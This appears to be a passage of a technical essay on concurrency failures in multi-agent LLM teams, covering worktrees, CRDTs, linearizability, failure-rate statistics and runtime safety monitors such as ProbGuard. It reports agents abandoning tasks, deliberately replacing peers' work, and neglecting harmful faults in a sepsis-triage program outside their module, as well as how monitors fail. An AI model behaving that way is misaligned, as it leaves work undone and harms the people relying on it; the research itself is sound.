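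Other agents give up their work. In *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem*, Escriva describes an early version of a shared wiki built by agents at Chroma, a database company. The wiki used git to detect conflicts and told an agent when a page had changed before it could save its edit. In all eight cases Escriva describes, the agent abandoned its edit. Only one was right to do so, because the information was already on the page. One of the others wrote that it would skip the page "to avoid further merge conflicts". CoAgent doesn't reject writes this way, but it lets a notified agent withdraw its work, and an agent that withdraws too readily leaves its task unfinished.

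## The case for keeping agents apart, and how often they collide

A notification arrives only after two agents have collided, and the agent that receives it may ignore it or give up its work. A team can avoid many collisions by keeping its agents from writing to the same state at the same time. The simplest way is to run one agent at a time. Lyu and colleagues consider this safe if each new agent inherits the full, updated context or starts with an empty one and rereads everything. But then having several agents doesn't make the team faster. Taking turns also doesn't stop an agent from deliberately replacing a peer's work, as Mediratta and colleagues saw in 15 percent of handovers.

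### Separate files and separate copies

Agents can work in parallel by dividing the files so that each has only one writer. This rules out lost updates without locks, version numbers or notifications. But somebody must know in advance which files each task will change, and agents often find this out only as they work. Dividing the files also doesn't protect what an agent reads. In both the canary example and the broken import, the agents never wrote to the same object.

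Giving each agent its own copy protects its reads too. Coding agents can do this with a git *worktree*, an extra working directory with its own branch of the repository. No other agent changes the files in that worktree while the agent reasons, however long that takes. The protection extends to command-line tools. An automatic formatter, which STORM's version checks can't block, changes only the copy of the agent that runs it. Agents combine their work only when their branches merge, one at a time. The strongest argument for separate copies is that safety doesn't depend on the model's judgement until the merge, whereas CoAgent relies on that judgement at every notification.

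But this isolation can lapse. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant that creates a new branch and worktree for every task. If the project isn't in a git repository, or the repository has no commits yet, the assistant works directly on the user's files. This keeps it from failing over a git problem, but two assistants working this way on the same project would have no protection from each other.

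### What the worktree experiment compared

Yang and colleagues support their case for concurrency control with an experiment by Geng and Neubig. In Geng and Neubig's system, CAID, a manager agent identifies the dependencies between parts of a project and assigns a part to an engineer agent only after all its dependencies have reached the main branch. Each engineer works in its own worktree, tests its code and commits it, and the manager merges the commit. If git reports a conflict, the engineer that made the commit pulls the latest main branch, resolves the conflict and submits again.

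Geng and Neubig compared this with a single agent and with a team that shared one workspace. All the agents ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. On PaperBench, two engineer agents reproduced the code of research papers, and another model graded the result. On Commit0-Lite, four engineer agents filled in missing library code.

| Arrangement | PaperBench score | Commit0-Lite score |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 57.2% | 53.1% |
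| Team in one workspace | 55.5% | 56.1% |
| Team with worktrees | 63.3% | 59.1% |

In the shared workspace that Yang and colleagues label "unisolated", the manager still tried to give engineers non-overlapping files and warned them not to interfere with one another. The 7.8-point gap on PaperBench therefore measures what worktrees add to these instructions. The gap might be larger against a team whose manager didn't try to divide the files.

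Geng and Neubig think the shared workspace did worse on PaperBench because the manager had to infer from the paper how to divide the work. Commit0 repositories already have files and tests that show the dependencies. This fits the general weakness of partitioning, which is limited by how well someone understands the task in advance.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. CAID beat the single agent on 13 of the 20 papers and lost on the other seven, with a one-sided p-value of 0.046 for the average gain. Geng and Neubig give no such test for worktrees against the shared workspace. Worktrees also add a merge step, so it is unclear from the scores how much of the gain came from fewer overwritten edits and how much from more careful integration. On PaperBench, the team cost about twice as much as the single agent and took 15 percent longer. In Liu and colleagues' tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6,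 agents in separate copies scored slightly below one agent.

Even when agents work in separate copies, the work must be divided sensibly. On the `simpy` repository, CAID passed 92.1 percent of the tests with four engineers but 44.3 percent with eight. With eight, the manager had assigned several engineers different functions in the same file, so their branches conflicted when merged.

### Merges that succeed and still break something

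Git merges two branches by comparing each with the version they started from. If the branches changed different files or different parts of the same file, git keeps both changes. It reports a conflict only where the edits overlap. The two edits behind the broken import are in different files, so git would merge them without reporting a conflict.

Separate copies also allow write skew, as snapshot isolation does, because each worktree acts like a database snapshot and a merge fails only when edits overlap. If the two accounts that hold 50 each were separate files, git would merge both withdrawals of 80 without a conflict.

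A reviewer could catch what git misses, but Lyu and colleagues argue that human and model reviewers usually can't reconstruct each agent's intentions from the merged code. For example, an agent may have added an odd-looking workaround for a good reason that isn't recorded in the file.

Tests are a more dependable check if they cover the broken behaviour and someone runs them on the merged code. In CAID, the engineers run tests in their own worktrees before they commit, and on Commit0 the manager is instructed not to run tests itself. Two branches can therefore pass separately but fail once merged, and nobody will notice until the next test run. Geng and Neubig tried having the manager review the code in every round before integration. On eight repositories, this raised the average pass rate from 55.1 to 60.2 percent, but runs took 64 percent longer. The review may have caught ordinary mistakes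 as well as bad merges.

Lyu and colleagues point out that much of what agents work on, such as production databases and live clusters, can't be copied. Agents can still take turns on these systems or divide the objects among themselves, but they lose the protection that worktrees give their reads.

### Updates that combine in any order

Two updates *commute* if applying them in either order gives the same result. Adding 5 and adding 3 commute, but setting a value to 5 and setting it to 3 do not. A *conflict-free replicated data type*, or CRDT, is a data structure that lets each agent edit its own copy without waiting and guarantees that any two copies that have received the same updates are identical. In a shared text, for example, every insertion has an identifier, and when two agents insert text at the same place, a fixed rule orders the insertions so that both survive.

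In *CodeCRDT*, Pugachev (2025) tested this with teams of up to five agents writing small web applications. One agent writes an outline with TODO markers, and the others claim the markers and fill in the code. To claim a marker, an agent writes its name next to it, waits 50 milliseconds and reads the entry again. If its name is still there, it starts work. When two agents claim the same marker, a fixed rule picks the winner, and every copy eventually shows the winner's name.

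That guarantee covers the final value of the entry, not what each agent sees after 50 milliseconds. Pugachev reports that one update in twenty takes 200 milliseconds or more to arrive. Two agents could therefore each see their own name in the entry and start on the same code.

In 600 runs, half with agents working in parallel and half in sequence, every document converged and no merge failed, but the code could still be wrong. Pugachev inspected 60 runs and found problems such as duplicate declarations and mismatched types in roughly 5 to 10 percent. This estimate is shaky because Pugachev also gives rates of 20 percent for simple tasks and 80 percent for complex ones, which can't average 5 to 10 percent. Parallel work ranged from 21 percent faster than sequential work to 39 percent slower, depending on the task.

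Copies can also agree and still break a rule about their content. If agents A and B subtract 60 and 70 from the account that holds 100, the subtractions commute and every copy agrees on −30, even if the balance must not go below zero. Lyu and colleagues point out that most business operations don't commute, and that CRDTs can't express rules that span several items.

### Two readings of one failure study

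The value of these precautions depends on how often agents collide. Yang and colleagues draw on *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a study known as MAST that sorts failures from seven agent frameworks into 14 types in three categories. Yang and colleagues put one category, "inter-agent misalignment", at 36.9 percent of failures and attribute it to stale reads and inconsistent state.

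The 36.9 percent comes from an early version of MAST with about 200 traces. The later version gives 32.3 percent across 1,642 traces labelled by a language model. More importantly, the category covers agents that restart a conversation, fail to ask for clarification, drift off the task, withhold information, ignore a peer's input or act against their own reasoning, whether or not shared state or timing is involved. Reading stale state could cause some of these failures. But the largest type, acting against one's own reasoning, makes up 13.2 of the 32.3 percentage points and can happen with only one agent.

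*ToMAS* (2026) explains the same category differently, attributing it to agents that don't correctly track one another's roles, knowledge or intentions. A failure may also have several causes, so *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows more than one label per failure. The MAST percentage therefore can't show how many failures concurrency control would prevent.

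Khan ran the stale-generation detector on the public MAST traces. Khan's software could parse 600 of the 1,242 traces, and the detector found no stale generation in those 600. If those traces are a fair sample of similar runs, the true rate is probably below 0.61 percent.

Khan's zero and Yang and colleagues' 36.9 percent can both come from the same study because Yang and colleagues interpreted a broad label, while Khan searched for one exact pattern. They also define shared state differently. Suppose agent A sends out a plan and B sends a correction, but C starts on the original plan before the correction reaches it. Yang and colleagues count this as a stale read because they treat a mailbox as shared state. Khan's software turned tool calls into reads and writes, so it would probably miss a failure that happened entirely in messages.

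Khan's result also leaves out more than half of the traces. Most of the missing ones come from AG2, a framework whose logs Khan's software could rarely parse. Khan suspects that these teams coordinate through messages and so lack the pattern, but hasn't checked. Of the 600 parsed traces, 585 come from four frameworks. Two of these, ChatDev and MetaGPT, run their agents in sequence, according to Pugachev, so one agent has little chance to write while another is generating. The software also named each item partly after the tool that used it, so a read and a write of the same item through different tools could look like accesses to different items.

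The zero is good evidence that stale generation did not cause the failures in those traces. It provides little information about teams that edit shared files in parallel, because few of the parsed traces have an agent reading shared state that another agent then changes.

Yang and colleagues also cite the benchmark Silo-Bench, where they trace 67.1 percent of failures to concurrency. More than half of those are premature submissions, which they attribute to missing *barriers*, points where agents must wait for one another. A barrier would prevent an agent from answering before its peers have reported, but better judgement about when to submit might also prevent this, so the lack of a barrier may not be the only cause.

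### How often agents collide in tests

Khan also built six small teams based on public examples for the agent frameworks LangGraph and AutoGen, and ran each team 100 times with GPT-4o. Five of the teams used only tools that keep no shared state, and none of their 500 sessions had a stale generation. In the sixth, a planner, an executor and a monitor shared a workspace with slots for the task, the progress and notes, and 90 of that team's 100 sessions had a stale generation.

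Khan concedes that this contrast follows largely from the definition, since no value can go stale when agents share nothing. The 90 percent figure also overstates the harm. In one flagged session, the planner had only changed the wording of the task from "Plan and execute" to "Continue executing". In a separate test with an editor and a reviewer, the detector flagged 143 cases, but the stale value changed the agent's decision in only 43, and all 43 decisions were the reviewer's.

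Khan took a second approach, asking which team designs make stale generation possible. Khan found that in six of 16 common layouts, one agent can read an item in the same step that another writes it. The six include hierarchical teams, swarms and designs in which all agents post to a common board. When Khan ran these six with agents acting concurrently, all 20 runs of each produced a stale generation with each of three models. The other ten layouts produced none.

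The six-in-16 figure is a share of designs, so it doesn't measure how common the problem is among teams in use or how often runs go wrong. Still, the result supports keeping agents apart, because the ten safe designs work by giving agents separate items, adding their updates together or having them take turns.

The ByteDance application deer-flow, in which a to-do list vanished at the end of a run, is built on LangGraph. LangGraph replaces a stored value with the latest update unless the developer supplies a *reducer*, a function that combines updates. Khan reproduced the loss with two to-do items and showed that deer-flow's own reducer prevents it. But the reducer clashed with another component that declared the same list with a different type, and removing the reducer brings the bug back. To keep updates compatible, all the components that use an item must therefore agree on how to handle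 it.

The deer-flow bug shows that an overwrite can go unreported in a widely used application, but it is weak evidence about timing. The step that erased the list ran after the step that filled it, so the loss would occur even if the agents took turns.

LangGraph stops with an error when two agents write to the same item in the same step and there is no reducer. Khan found reports mentioning this error in 34 outside projects, which shows that developers do run into conflicting writes. However, these reports cover only writes that LangGraph refused. Searching for an error message can't find writes that were lost silently, because they don't produce one.

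Letta, another agent platform, lets several agents share one block of memory. Its documentation warns that concurrent edits can lose updates and advises developers to give each agent a separate section. To see what happens without separate sections, Khan asked four agents to each add a step to a shared plan at the same time. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared, leaving an average of one per round.

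None of this gives a failure rate for teams in everyday use. Khan wrote in June 2026 that nobody had established one, and that it would require recording the operations of deployed systems and separating concurrency failures from reasoning errors. The relevant tests since then, such as one from November 2026 on the safety of agent teams, also use laboratory tasks.

### Teams that fail without colliding

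Some teams fail because of how they divide responsibility. In two CAID runs on the `minitorch` repository, the pass rate was 34.3 percent when the manager assigned an engineer to a file that much of the other code needed, and 8.7 percent when the manager left that file unassigned. A rule about the order of writes would not have helped the second team.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem in the November experiments. A manager agent divided a program into eight modules and gave each to a different coder, all in a shared workspace. In one task, the program had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. It was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both on the data provided.

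With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than that of a single agent's program. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was only about one point. Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the problem to *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams tested the whole program less often than a single agent did. They were also less likely to fix the program when they noticed it would miss patients, because the fault lay outside their own module.

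A regression across five models supports this explanation. On average, the team scored 24 points below the single agent. The gap shrank by 84 percent, to 4 points, once the regression controlled for whether any agent had tested the whole program, found a harmful result and tried to fix it. The link was weaker in a second task, a news recommender, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

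The most reliable remedy was to put one coder in charge of safety for the whole program and have the manager write a safety specification. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the single-agent range. Neither measure controls when agents write, so the recovery suggests a cause other than the order of their writes. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the regression doesn't include collisions, and a safety lead who tests the whole program would also find damage from lost updates.

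The experiment also suggests a drawback to keeping agents apart. Dividing a program into modules with one owner each reduces conflicting writes, but it also gives each agent a reason to treat faults in other modules as another agent's job. Srinivasan and colleagues let their safety lead modify any file in the workspace, which means two agents could again write to the same file.

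## Which guarantees survive when agents choose at random

A failure rate measured on one team of agents may not hold for the next, partly because a language model samples its output. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026), which tests agents such as customer-service assistants against European data protection law, points out that the same deployment can comply in one dialogue and break the rules in another, with no change to its code, prompt or model weights. How much this matters depends on what a guarantee is about:

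- A *per-history claim* is about one recorded run, such as "no agent acted on a stale balance in this run".
- A *universal claim* is about every run a system can produce, such as "no run overdraws the account".
- A *probabilistic claim* is about how often something happens, such as "at most one run in a hundred overdraws the account".

### Claims that hold whatever the model writes

A per-history claim concerns events that have already happened. Khan's detector checks a history for a stale generation by comparing recorded values and times, so the result doesn't depend on what else the model might have written.

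A guarantee about every run still holds when agents choose at random, because it covers every choice they could make. This is true whether the guarantee comes from a model checker's search or from a tool such as `withdraw(n)`. If no run can overdraw the account, the probability of an overdraft is zero.

The proofs in Khan's paper apply unchanged to agents that sample their outputs, because they hold whatever values an operation writes. The paper's formal description treats an agent's output as a function of what the agent read, but Khan points out that none of the proofs uses this assumption.

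Determinism matters only when someone concludes from a stale reading that the agent would have acted differently on the current value. The history records what the agent did with the old value, but not what it would have done with the new one. Khan proposes to estimate the difference by putting the current value into the prompt, running the prompt many times and counting how often the output changes. In tests, the stale value changed the decision in anywhere from 0 percent of flagged cases, for an agent that worked independently of the reading, to 100 percent, for one whose job was to assess it.

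Khan also assumes that the outputs never differ when the old and new values are equal, which is true of a deterministic model but not of one that samples. Suppose an agent picks a morning flight in 70 percent of runs and an evening flight in 30 percent, whatever the date. Two independent runs from an identical prompt will differ 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A fair test has to subtract this background variation before attributing any difference to the stale value.

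Claims about a single run, or about which runs are possible, are not enough to support a probabilistic claim. One clean history is a single sample, and a model checker's counterexample shows that a run is possible but not how likely it is. Even a proof that every run meets a correctness condition, such as linearizability, can leave the probabilities undetermined.

### Correct runs with the wrong odds

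Linearizability guarantees that every history of calls on a shared object, such as a tool, could also have come from an *atomic* object, whose calls take effect instantly. *Linearizable Implementations Do Not Suffice for Randomized Distributed Computation* (Golab, Higham and Woelfel, 2011) shows that when programs make random choices, replacing an atomic object with a linearizable one can make a bad outcome much more likely, even though it adds no new outcomes.

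The proofs use a *scheduler*, a rule that decides which process takes the next step. It represents everything that affects timing, such as network delays and server load, and the proofs cover the worst possible scheduler.

*Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (Attiya and Enea, 2019) gives an example in which a scheduler leaks a secret bit through a shared stack. The example also works if a coin flip replaces the secret. Suppose a stack of tickets holds ticket 0 with ticket 1 on top. Agents A and B each take one ticket from the top. Agent C adds ticket 2 and then flips a fair coin marked 0 and 1. The outcome is bad if A gets the ticket whose number the coin shows.

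With an atomic stack, no scheduler can cause the bad outcome more than half the time. If A takes its ticket before the flip, the coin matches it at most half the time. If A takes its ticket after the flip, C has already added ticket 2, and B can remove only one of the two tickets above ticket 0. A therefore can't get ticket 0, so the bad outcome is impossible when the coin shows 0.

Now suppose the stack keeps its tickets in an array, as in a published design that Attiya and Enea use. A call to take a ticket first reads how many slots are in use, then searches downward from there and removes the first ticket it finds. The scheduler lets A and B both read that two slots are in use, and pauses them. C puts ticket 2 in the third slot and flips the coin. The scheduler then chooses who continues first:

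| Coin | First to continue | A's ticket | B's ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | A | 1 | 0 |

A now gets the matching ticket every time, so the probability of the bad outcome has risen from at most one half to one. Both runs are still linearizable, because A and B started their calls before C added ticket 2, which allows both removals to be ordered before C's call. The scheduler chose the order of those two removals only after the coin flip, using its result.

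A scheduler can sometimes shift the odds without access to the result of the coin flip. In another example from Golab and colleagues, a register holds 1. A writer sets it to 2, flips a coin, and then writes either 0 or 2. A reader reads the register once, and the scheduler orders the steps to make the average reading as low as possible. With an atomic register, the lowest possible average is 1. The scheduler can achieve this by running the reader first, when it reads 1, or last, when it reads 0 or 2 with equal probability.

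The linearizable version of this register stores its value in three bits, numbered 0 to 2. To store a value v, the writer sets bit v to 1 and then clears all lower bits. The reader scans upward until it finds a 1, then checks the lower bits again in case a smaller value has arrived. The scheduler uses the same plan whatever the coin shows:

1. The reader scans upward, finds 0 in bit 0 and 1 in bit 1, and pauses.
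2. The writer completes both writes.
3. The reader checks bit 0 again. If the coin led the writer to store 0, that bit is now 1 and the reader returns 0. Otherwise the reader returns 1.

The average reading is now one half, although each run on its own is still linearizable.

### Fixing the order as the run proceeds

Golab and colleagues introduced a stricter condition that prevents this. An implementation is *strongly linearizable* if there is a function f that gives every history, including unfinished ones, a legal sequential order, such that whenever history G is the beginning of history H, f(G) is the beginning of f(H). As the run continues, f can add calls to the end of the order but can't rearrange those already in it.

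The array stack breaks this rule. Let G be the run up to the moment when C has finished adding ticket 2. The only legal order is B, A, C if the coin then shows 0, and A, B, C if it shows 1. C's call is complete in G, so f(G) has to include it and everything before it, but f(G) can't start with both B and A.

Golab and colleagues proved that a scheduler that sees each coin flip immediately gains no extra power when strongly linearizable objects replace atomic ones. In general, no weaker condition ensures this. Like ordinary linearizability, strong linearizability is local, so developers can check each tool separately. Golab and colleagues also proved that no equally general condition exists for a weaker scheduler that can't step in between a process's coin flip and its next call.

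Attiya and Enea connected this result to *hyperproperties*, which are properties of sets of runs. For example, "the average response time over all runs is under a second" is a hyperproperty because it can't be checked on a single run, unlike "the average response time in this run is under a second". A bound on a failure rate and the requirement that a secret not affect what other users see are also hyperproperties.

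Attiya and Enea define a condition that preserves all hyperproperties. For every scheduler that runs a program with the real object, there must be a scheduler that runs it with the simpler, specified object and produces exactly the same set of observable runs. When the specified object is atomic, this condition is equivalent to strong linearizability. It can be proved by working forward from the start and showing that each step of the real object matches zero or more steps of the specified object. The proof is easiest when every call takes effect at a fixed line of code.

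In *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation*, Derrick, Doherty and colleagues (2021) found that forward simulation fails as a proof method for runs that never end. In their example, two threads try to add to a counter, and each attempt makes the other thread's attempt fail. A scheduler can keep both trying forever, whereas an atomic counter would let both finish. They repaired the method by ruling out an endless series of steps that match nothing in the specified object. This repair matters when proving that something will eventually happen.

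Strong linearizability is sometimes impossible. *Blunting an Adversary Against Randomized Concurrent Programs with Linearizable Implementations* (Attiya, Enea and Welch, 2021) discusses a standard way to replicate a register across machines that communicate by messages, for which no strongly linearizable replacement exists. The paper gives a small coin-flipping program that terminates with probability at least one half when its registers are atomic. With the replicated registers, a scheduler can prevent it from ever terminating.

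The remedy adds more randomness. Each operation on the replicated register normally starts by querying the machines for the latest value. The modified operation repeats this query several times and picks one of the results at random, so the scheduler can't reliably control the result that is used. With two repetitions, the program terminates with probability at least one eighth, and with more repetitions the probabilities approach those of atomic registers.

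### When the length of an answer sets the schedule

A scheduler whose decisions can depend on coin flips is less artificial than it may sound, because agents also link chance to timing. A long answer takes longer to generate than a short one, so a model's random choices affect when its next tool call takes effect.

An agent's random choices can affect failure rates by changing when it acts, even when every tool is atomic. Suppose an account holds 100, bills of 60 and 70 are due, and the agents have the tools `get_balance` and `pay(n)`. Agent A reads the balance at the start. In half of its runs it pays after 5 seconds, and in the other half it writes a long explanation first and pays after 30 seconds. Agent B reads the balance at 10 seconds and acts at 20 seconds.

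| A's answer | A pays 60 at | B reads | B's action | Final balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 s | 40 | Declines | 40 |
| Long | 30 s | 100 | Pays 70 | −30 |

The account is overdrawn in half the runs. If A moves to a service that generates text ten times as fast, even the long answer takes only 3 seconds. B then always reads 40 and the account is never overdrawn, although the prompts, the tools and the answer probabilities are the same. A test that replaces the models with instant replies could therefore miss the failure.

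The effect that Golab and colleagues describe is narrower, because it can arise only when one agent makes a random choice while another agent's tool call is still in progress. For most agents this window is short, since the tools in a median step take 0.1 seconds. Slow calls and replicated stores give the effect more opportunity to occur. The theorems describe worst cases and predate today's tool-using agents, so they don't indicate how often the effect occurs in practice. They also assume that the object's own code is deterministic, which excludes tools that call a language model internally.

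Developers can avoid the problem for many tools. If `withdraw(n)` checks and changes the balance in one atomic step, that step fixes the withdrawal's place in the order. Golab and colleagues note that any object can have a strongly linearizable implementation on hardware with *compare-and-swap*, an instruction that replaces a value only if it still equals an expected one. The ordinary timing effect in the account example is probably the larger concern for most teams, and strong linearizability doesn't remove it.

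### Probabilities learned from recorded runs

Because a failure rate depends on both the agents' choices and their timing, some researchers estimate it from recorded behaviour. They fit a *Markov chain*, a set of states with a probability for each move between them. A probabilistic model checker then calculates the chance of ever reaching a bad state.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025; an earlier version was called *Pro2Guard*, 2025) uses this method to warn agents before they do something unsafe. In its running example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. A developer chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen, and each possible combination is a state. The system then counts the moves between states in recorded runs. When the stove is off and the robot is in the kitchen,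 the probability of moving to the state with the stove on is 31/184, or about 17 percent.

A move that never appears in the recordings may still be possible. ProbGuard therefore adds one to the count of every move that the developer considers possible:

P(i → j) = (moves from i to j + 1) / (all moves from i + number of possible moves from i)

While the agent runs, the monitor uses the current state to look up the probability of staying safe. If that probability falls below a threshold, the monitor adds a warning to the agent's prompt or stops the agent.

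The same calculation could apply to the shared account. Suppose that after A reads the balance, there is a 15 percent chance that B also reads it before A pays, and that 90 percent of the cases where this happens end in an overdraft. The predicted risk of an overdraft is then 0.15 × 0.9 = 13.5 percent. That leaves an 86.5 percent chance of staying safe, so a monitor with a 90 percent threshold would intervene.

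The accuracy of this prediction depends on the choice of states. A Markov chain assumes that the future depends only on the current state. If the state records the balance but not who has read it, a run in which B holds an old reading looks the same as one in which B hasn't read anything. Wang and colleagues name this assumption as a main threat to their results. Their statistical error bounds account for the error from having limited samples, but not for a poor choice of states.

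They tested ProbGuard on household tasks in a simulator, with an agent running GPT-4o mini.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warns the agent below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stops the agent below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |

The warnings prevented about two thirds of the unsafe runs and moderately reduced the number of completed tasks. Stopping the agent prevented more unsafe runs but left most tasks unfinished. In a driving simulator without a language model, the monitor gave no false alarms at a threshold of 30 percent. At 50 percent it raised alarms in 75 percent of safe runs, and at 70 percent in all of them. The predictions can therefore serve as a warning signal, but they need further testing before developers can treat them as accurate failure rates.

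*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) learns a *Markov decision process* and keeps updating it while the agent works. This kind of model separates the agent's choice of action from the action's random result. In one illustration, a program-repair agent follows a hypothesis about a bug with a code search 75 percent of the time and with a search for similar function calls 25 percent of the time. The model checker can calculate the maximum probability of a successful repair. This is the probability if the agent always makes the best choice, so the agent's real success rate can be lower. The maximum probability of a failure is a worst case.

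Neither system has been shown to predict races between agents. Koohestani presents AgentGuard as a proof of concept and leaves multi-agent analysis to future work, while Wang and colleagues tested household agents and vehicles one at a time. Dantas and colleagues conclude more generally that runtime monitors provide guarantees only for single steps or short horizons.

ProbGuard collects its runs before deployment and doesn't update them afterwards, so a change to the model, the prompt or the workload can also make the learned probabilities wrong. A new model may choose different actions, and a heavier workload may make agents overlap more often even if they choose the same actions. The monitor's warnings also change the agent's behaviour, so later runs come from a different process than the recorded ones.

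AgentGuard's updates help, but old data can hide a change for a long time. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recorded moves from a state were bad, a rate of 2 percent. A new model then raises the true rate to 20 percent. After another 100 moves, 20 of them bad, the estimate has risen only to 3.6 percent (40 of 1,100). Discarding old data would speed up the response, but the estimate would be less certain with fewer samples. Koohestani suggests using learning methods designed for changing environments.

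### How many runs are enough

A simpler approach is to run the whole team many times and count the failures. *Hoeffding's inequality* gives the number of independent runs this requires. If p is the true failure rate, p̂ is the observed rate in n runs and ε is the allowed error, then

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For an error of at most 10 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05. This gives n ≥ ln(40) / (2 × 0.1²) = 184.4, so the team needs 185 runs. The number of runs is inversely proportional to the square of the allowed error, so an error of at most 1 point requires 18,445 runs.

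Wang and colleagues calculate that their driving models would need between 185 and 1,016 recorded runs for the 10-point guarantee, depending on the scenario. They used 30 per scenario, saying they wanted to test whether the warnings were useful with little data. By Hoeffding's inequality, 30 runs allow an error of about 25 points on a single rate. Khan assumes that 100 or more repeated prompts are enough to estimate the effect of a stale value to within 10 points. With exactly 100, the inequality guarantees that accuracy with only about 73 percent confidence.

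A team that never fails in testing allows a tighter bound. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence:

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At a 1 percent failure rate, a team that completes 1,000 runs a day could see ten failures daily. A universal proof can rule out failures that no practical number of tests would exclude. In Khan's test, 120 retracted plans left no results behind, but that alone is consistent with a failure rate of up to 2.5 percent. The proof rules out leftover results for the runtime it describes, as long as its assumptions hold.

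Both sampling formulas require independent runs drawn from the workload the team will face. Suppose a developer runs ten tasks 30 times each and sees no failures. If the task alone determines whether the team fails, the 300 runs contain only ten independent observations, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 26 percent instead of 1 percent. Repeating the same ten tasks more times wouldn't lower it.

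Independence also matters when a developer combines several imperfect checks. Two detectors that each miss 5 percent of violations will both miss the same violation 0.25 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but 5 percent of the time if the same cases fool both. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper bound on the probability of breaking a security policy, and this bound holds however the errors are correlated. Such a bound would suit a team whose agents all run the same model, since they may well make the same mistakes.

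## Whether a bad interleaving can be replayed and its alternatives explored

Counting failures over many runs gives a failure rate but doesn't explain any single failure. A developer with a failed run usually wants to reproduce it, then find which other interleavings would also fail. Tools for multithreaded programs can do both by controlling how threads are scheduled and rerunning the program. With agents, reproducing the run is fairly easy, but exploring other interleavings is much harder.

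### Rerunning the program under chosen schedules

*Stateless model checking* explores a real program by running it repeatedly, each time under a different schedule. Unlike TLC, which stores the states of an abstract model, a stateless checker keeps only a list of scheduling decisions. To return to an earlier point, it restarts the program and repeats those decisions. Patrice Godefroid pioneered the approach at Bell Labs in the 1990s with a tool called VeriSoft. Musuvathi, Qadeer and colleagues later applied it to large Windows programs with CHESS, which they describe in *Finding and Reproducing Heisenbugs in Concurrent Programs*. CHESS adds a thin layer between the program and the system's threading functions, lets one thread run at a time, and controls which thread goes next.

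A nightly test of a concurrency library hung after passing for months. One worker had registered to process a set of tasks while another was cancelling them, and they deadlocked only when execution switched between them at two particular points. CHESS found the deadlock in just over 20 seconds, after trying 6,737 interleavings, and could then repeat it at will from the saved schedule.

Reproducing a run means controlling everything that can vary. Musuvathi and colleagues distinguish *interleaving nondeterminism*, the order and timing of the threads' steps, from *input nondeterminism*, the values that reach the program from outside. CHESS searches over interleavings but mostly relies on the tester to keep inputs the same. It records and replays only a few inputs itself, such as clock readings and random numbers. If other inputs vary between runs, the search continues but covers fewer interleavings.

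The harness can control how the agents' tool calls interleave by holding them and releasing them one at a time. The model's output counts as an input, and it varies far more than a clock reading.

### Skipping orders that make no difference

Two steps are *independent* if swapping them when they are adjacent changes neither their results nor the state they leave behind. Steps on different objects are usually independent, and so are two reads of the same object. *Partial-order reduction* groups the orders that differ only by swaps of adjacent independent steps and runs one from each group.

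Suppose three agents take ten steps each, and each agent writes once to a common file while its other nine steps touch nothing the others use. Only the order of the three writes matters, so a checker can test one interleaving for each of the six possible orders instead of all 5.6 trillion. It can find these orders by running the program once, looking for pairs of conflicting steps, and scheduling further runs that reverse those pairs.

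Khan used GenMC, a stateless model checker, to test the locking protocol behind one of the runtimes that prevent stale generation. Each agent locked an item, read it and wrote it back. GenMC explored 2 executions for two agents, 6 for three and 24 for four, matching the number of orders in which they can take the lock. It found no lost updates. But this tests only the lock, whose code is deterministic. Such checkers aim to explore every execution of a program without loops, according to *Dynamic Robustness Verification Against Weak Memory (Extended Version)* (2025). An agent is a model running in a loop, so a developer would have to limit the number of turns to use such a checker on agents.

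### Random schedules with a guaranteed chance

When there are too many groups to test, a tool can choose schedules at random. *Concurrency Testing in the Linux Kernel via eBPF* (2025) reports that random methods tend to outperform systematic ones on large programs. But choosing the next thread by coin flip at every step works badly. For example, a bug may appear only when one of two threads takes 20 steps before the other starts, and coin flips produce that order about once in a million runs.

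*A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, by Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, introduced *probabilistic concurrency testing*, which makes fewer random choices. The method depends on a bug's *depth* d, the smallest number of ordering constraints enough to trigger it. Atomicity violations generally have depth two. For example, to overdraw the account that holds 100, A must read the balance before B pays, and B must read it before A pays.

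For n agents that take at most k steps in total, the scheduler works as follows:

1. It gives the agents random priorities.
2. It picks d − 1 random steps as change points.
3. It always runs the agent with the highest priority that isn't blocked. When an agent reaches a change point, its priority drops below all the initial ones.

The probability of finding a given bug of depth d in one run is then at least

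1 / (n × k^(d−1))

With three agents, 30 steps in total and a bug of depth two, each run has at least a 1/(3 × 30) = 1/90 chance of finding the bug. In the account example, suppose a third agent, C, does unrelated work. The overdraft occurs if A starts with the lowest priority (probability 1/3) and the change point comes just after B reads the balance (probability 1/30). B reads 100 and drops below A. Once C has finished, A reads 100 and pays 60, and then B resumes and pays 70. The scheduler needs at most 90 runs on average to find the bug, and 269 runs give at least a 95 percent chance of finding it.

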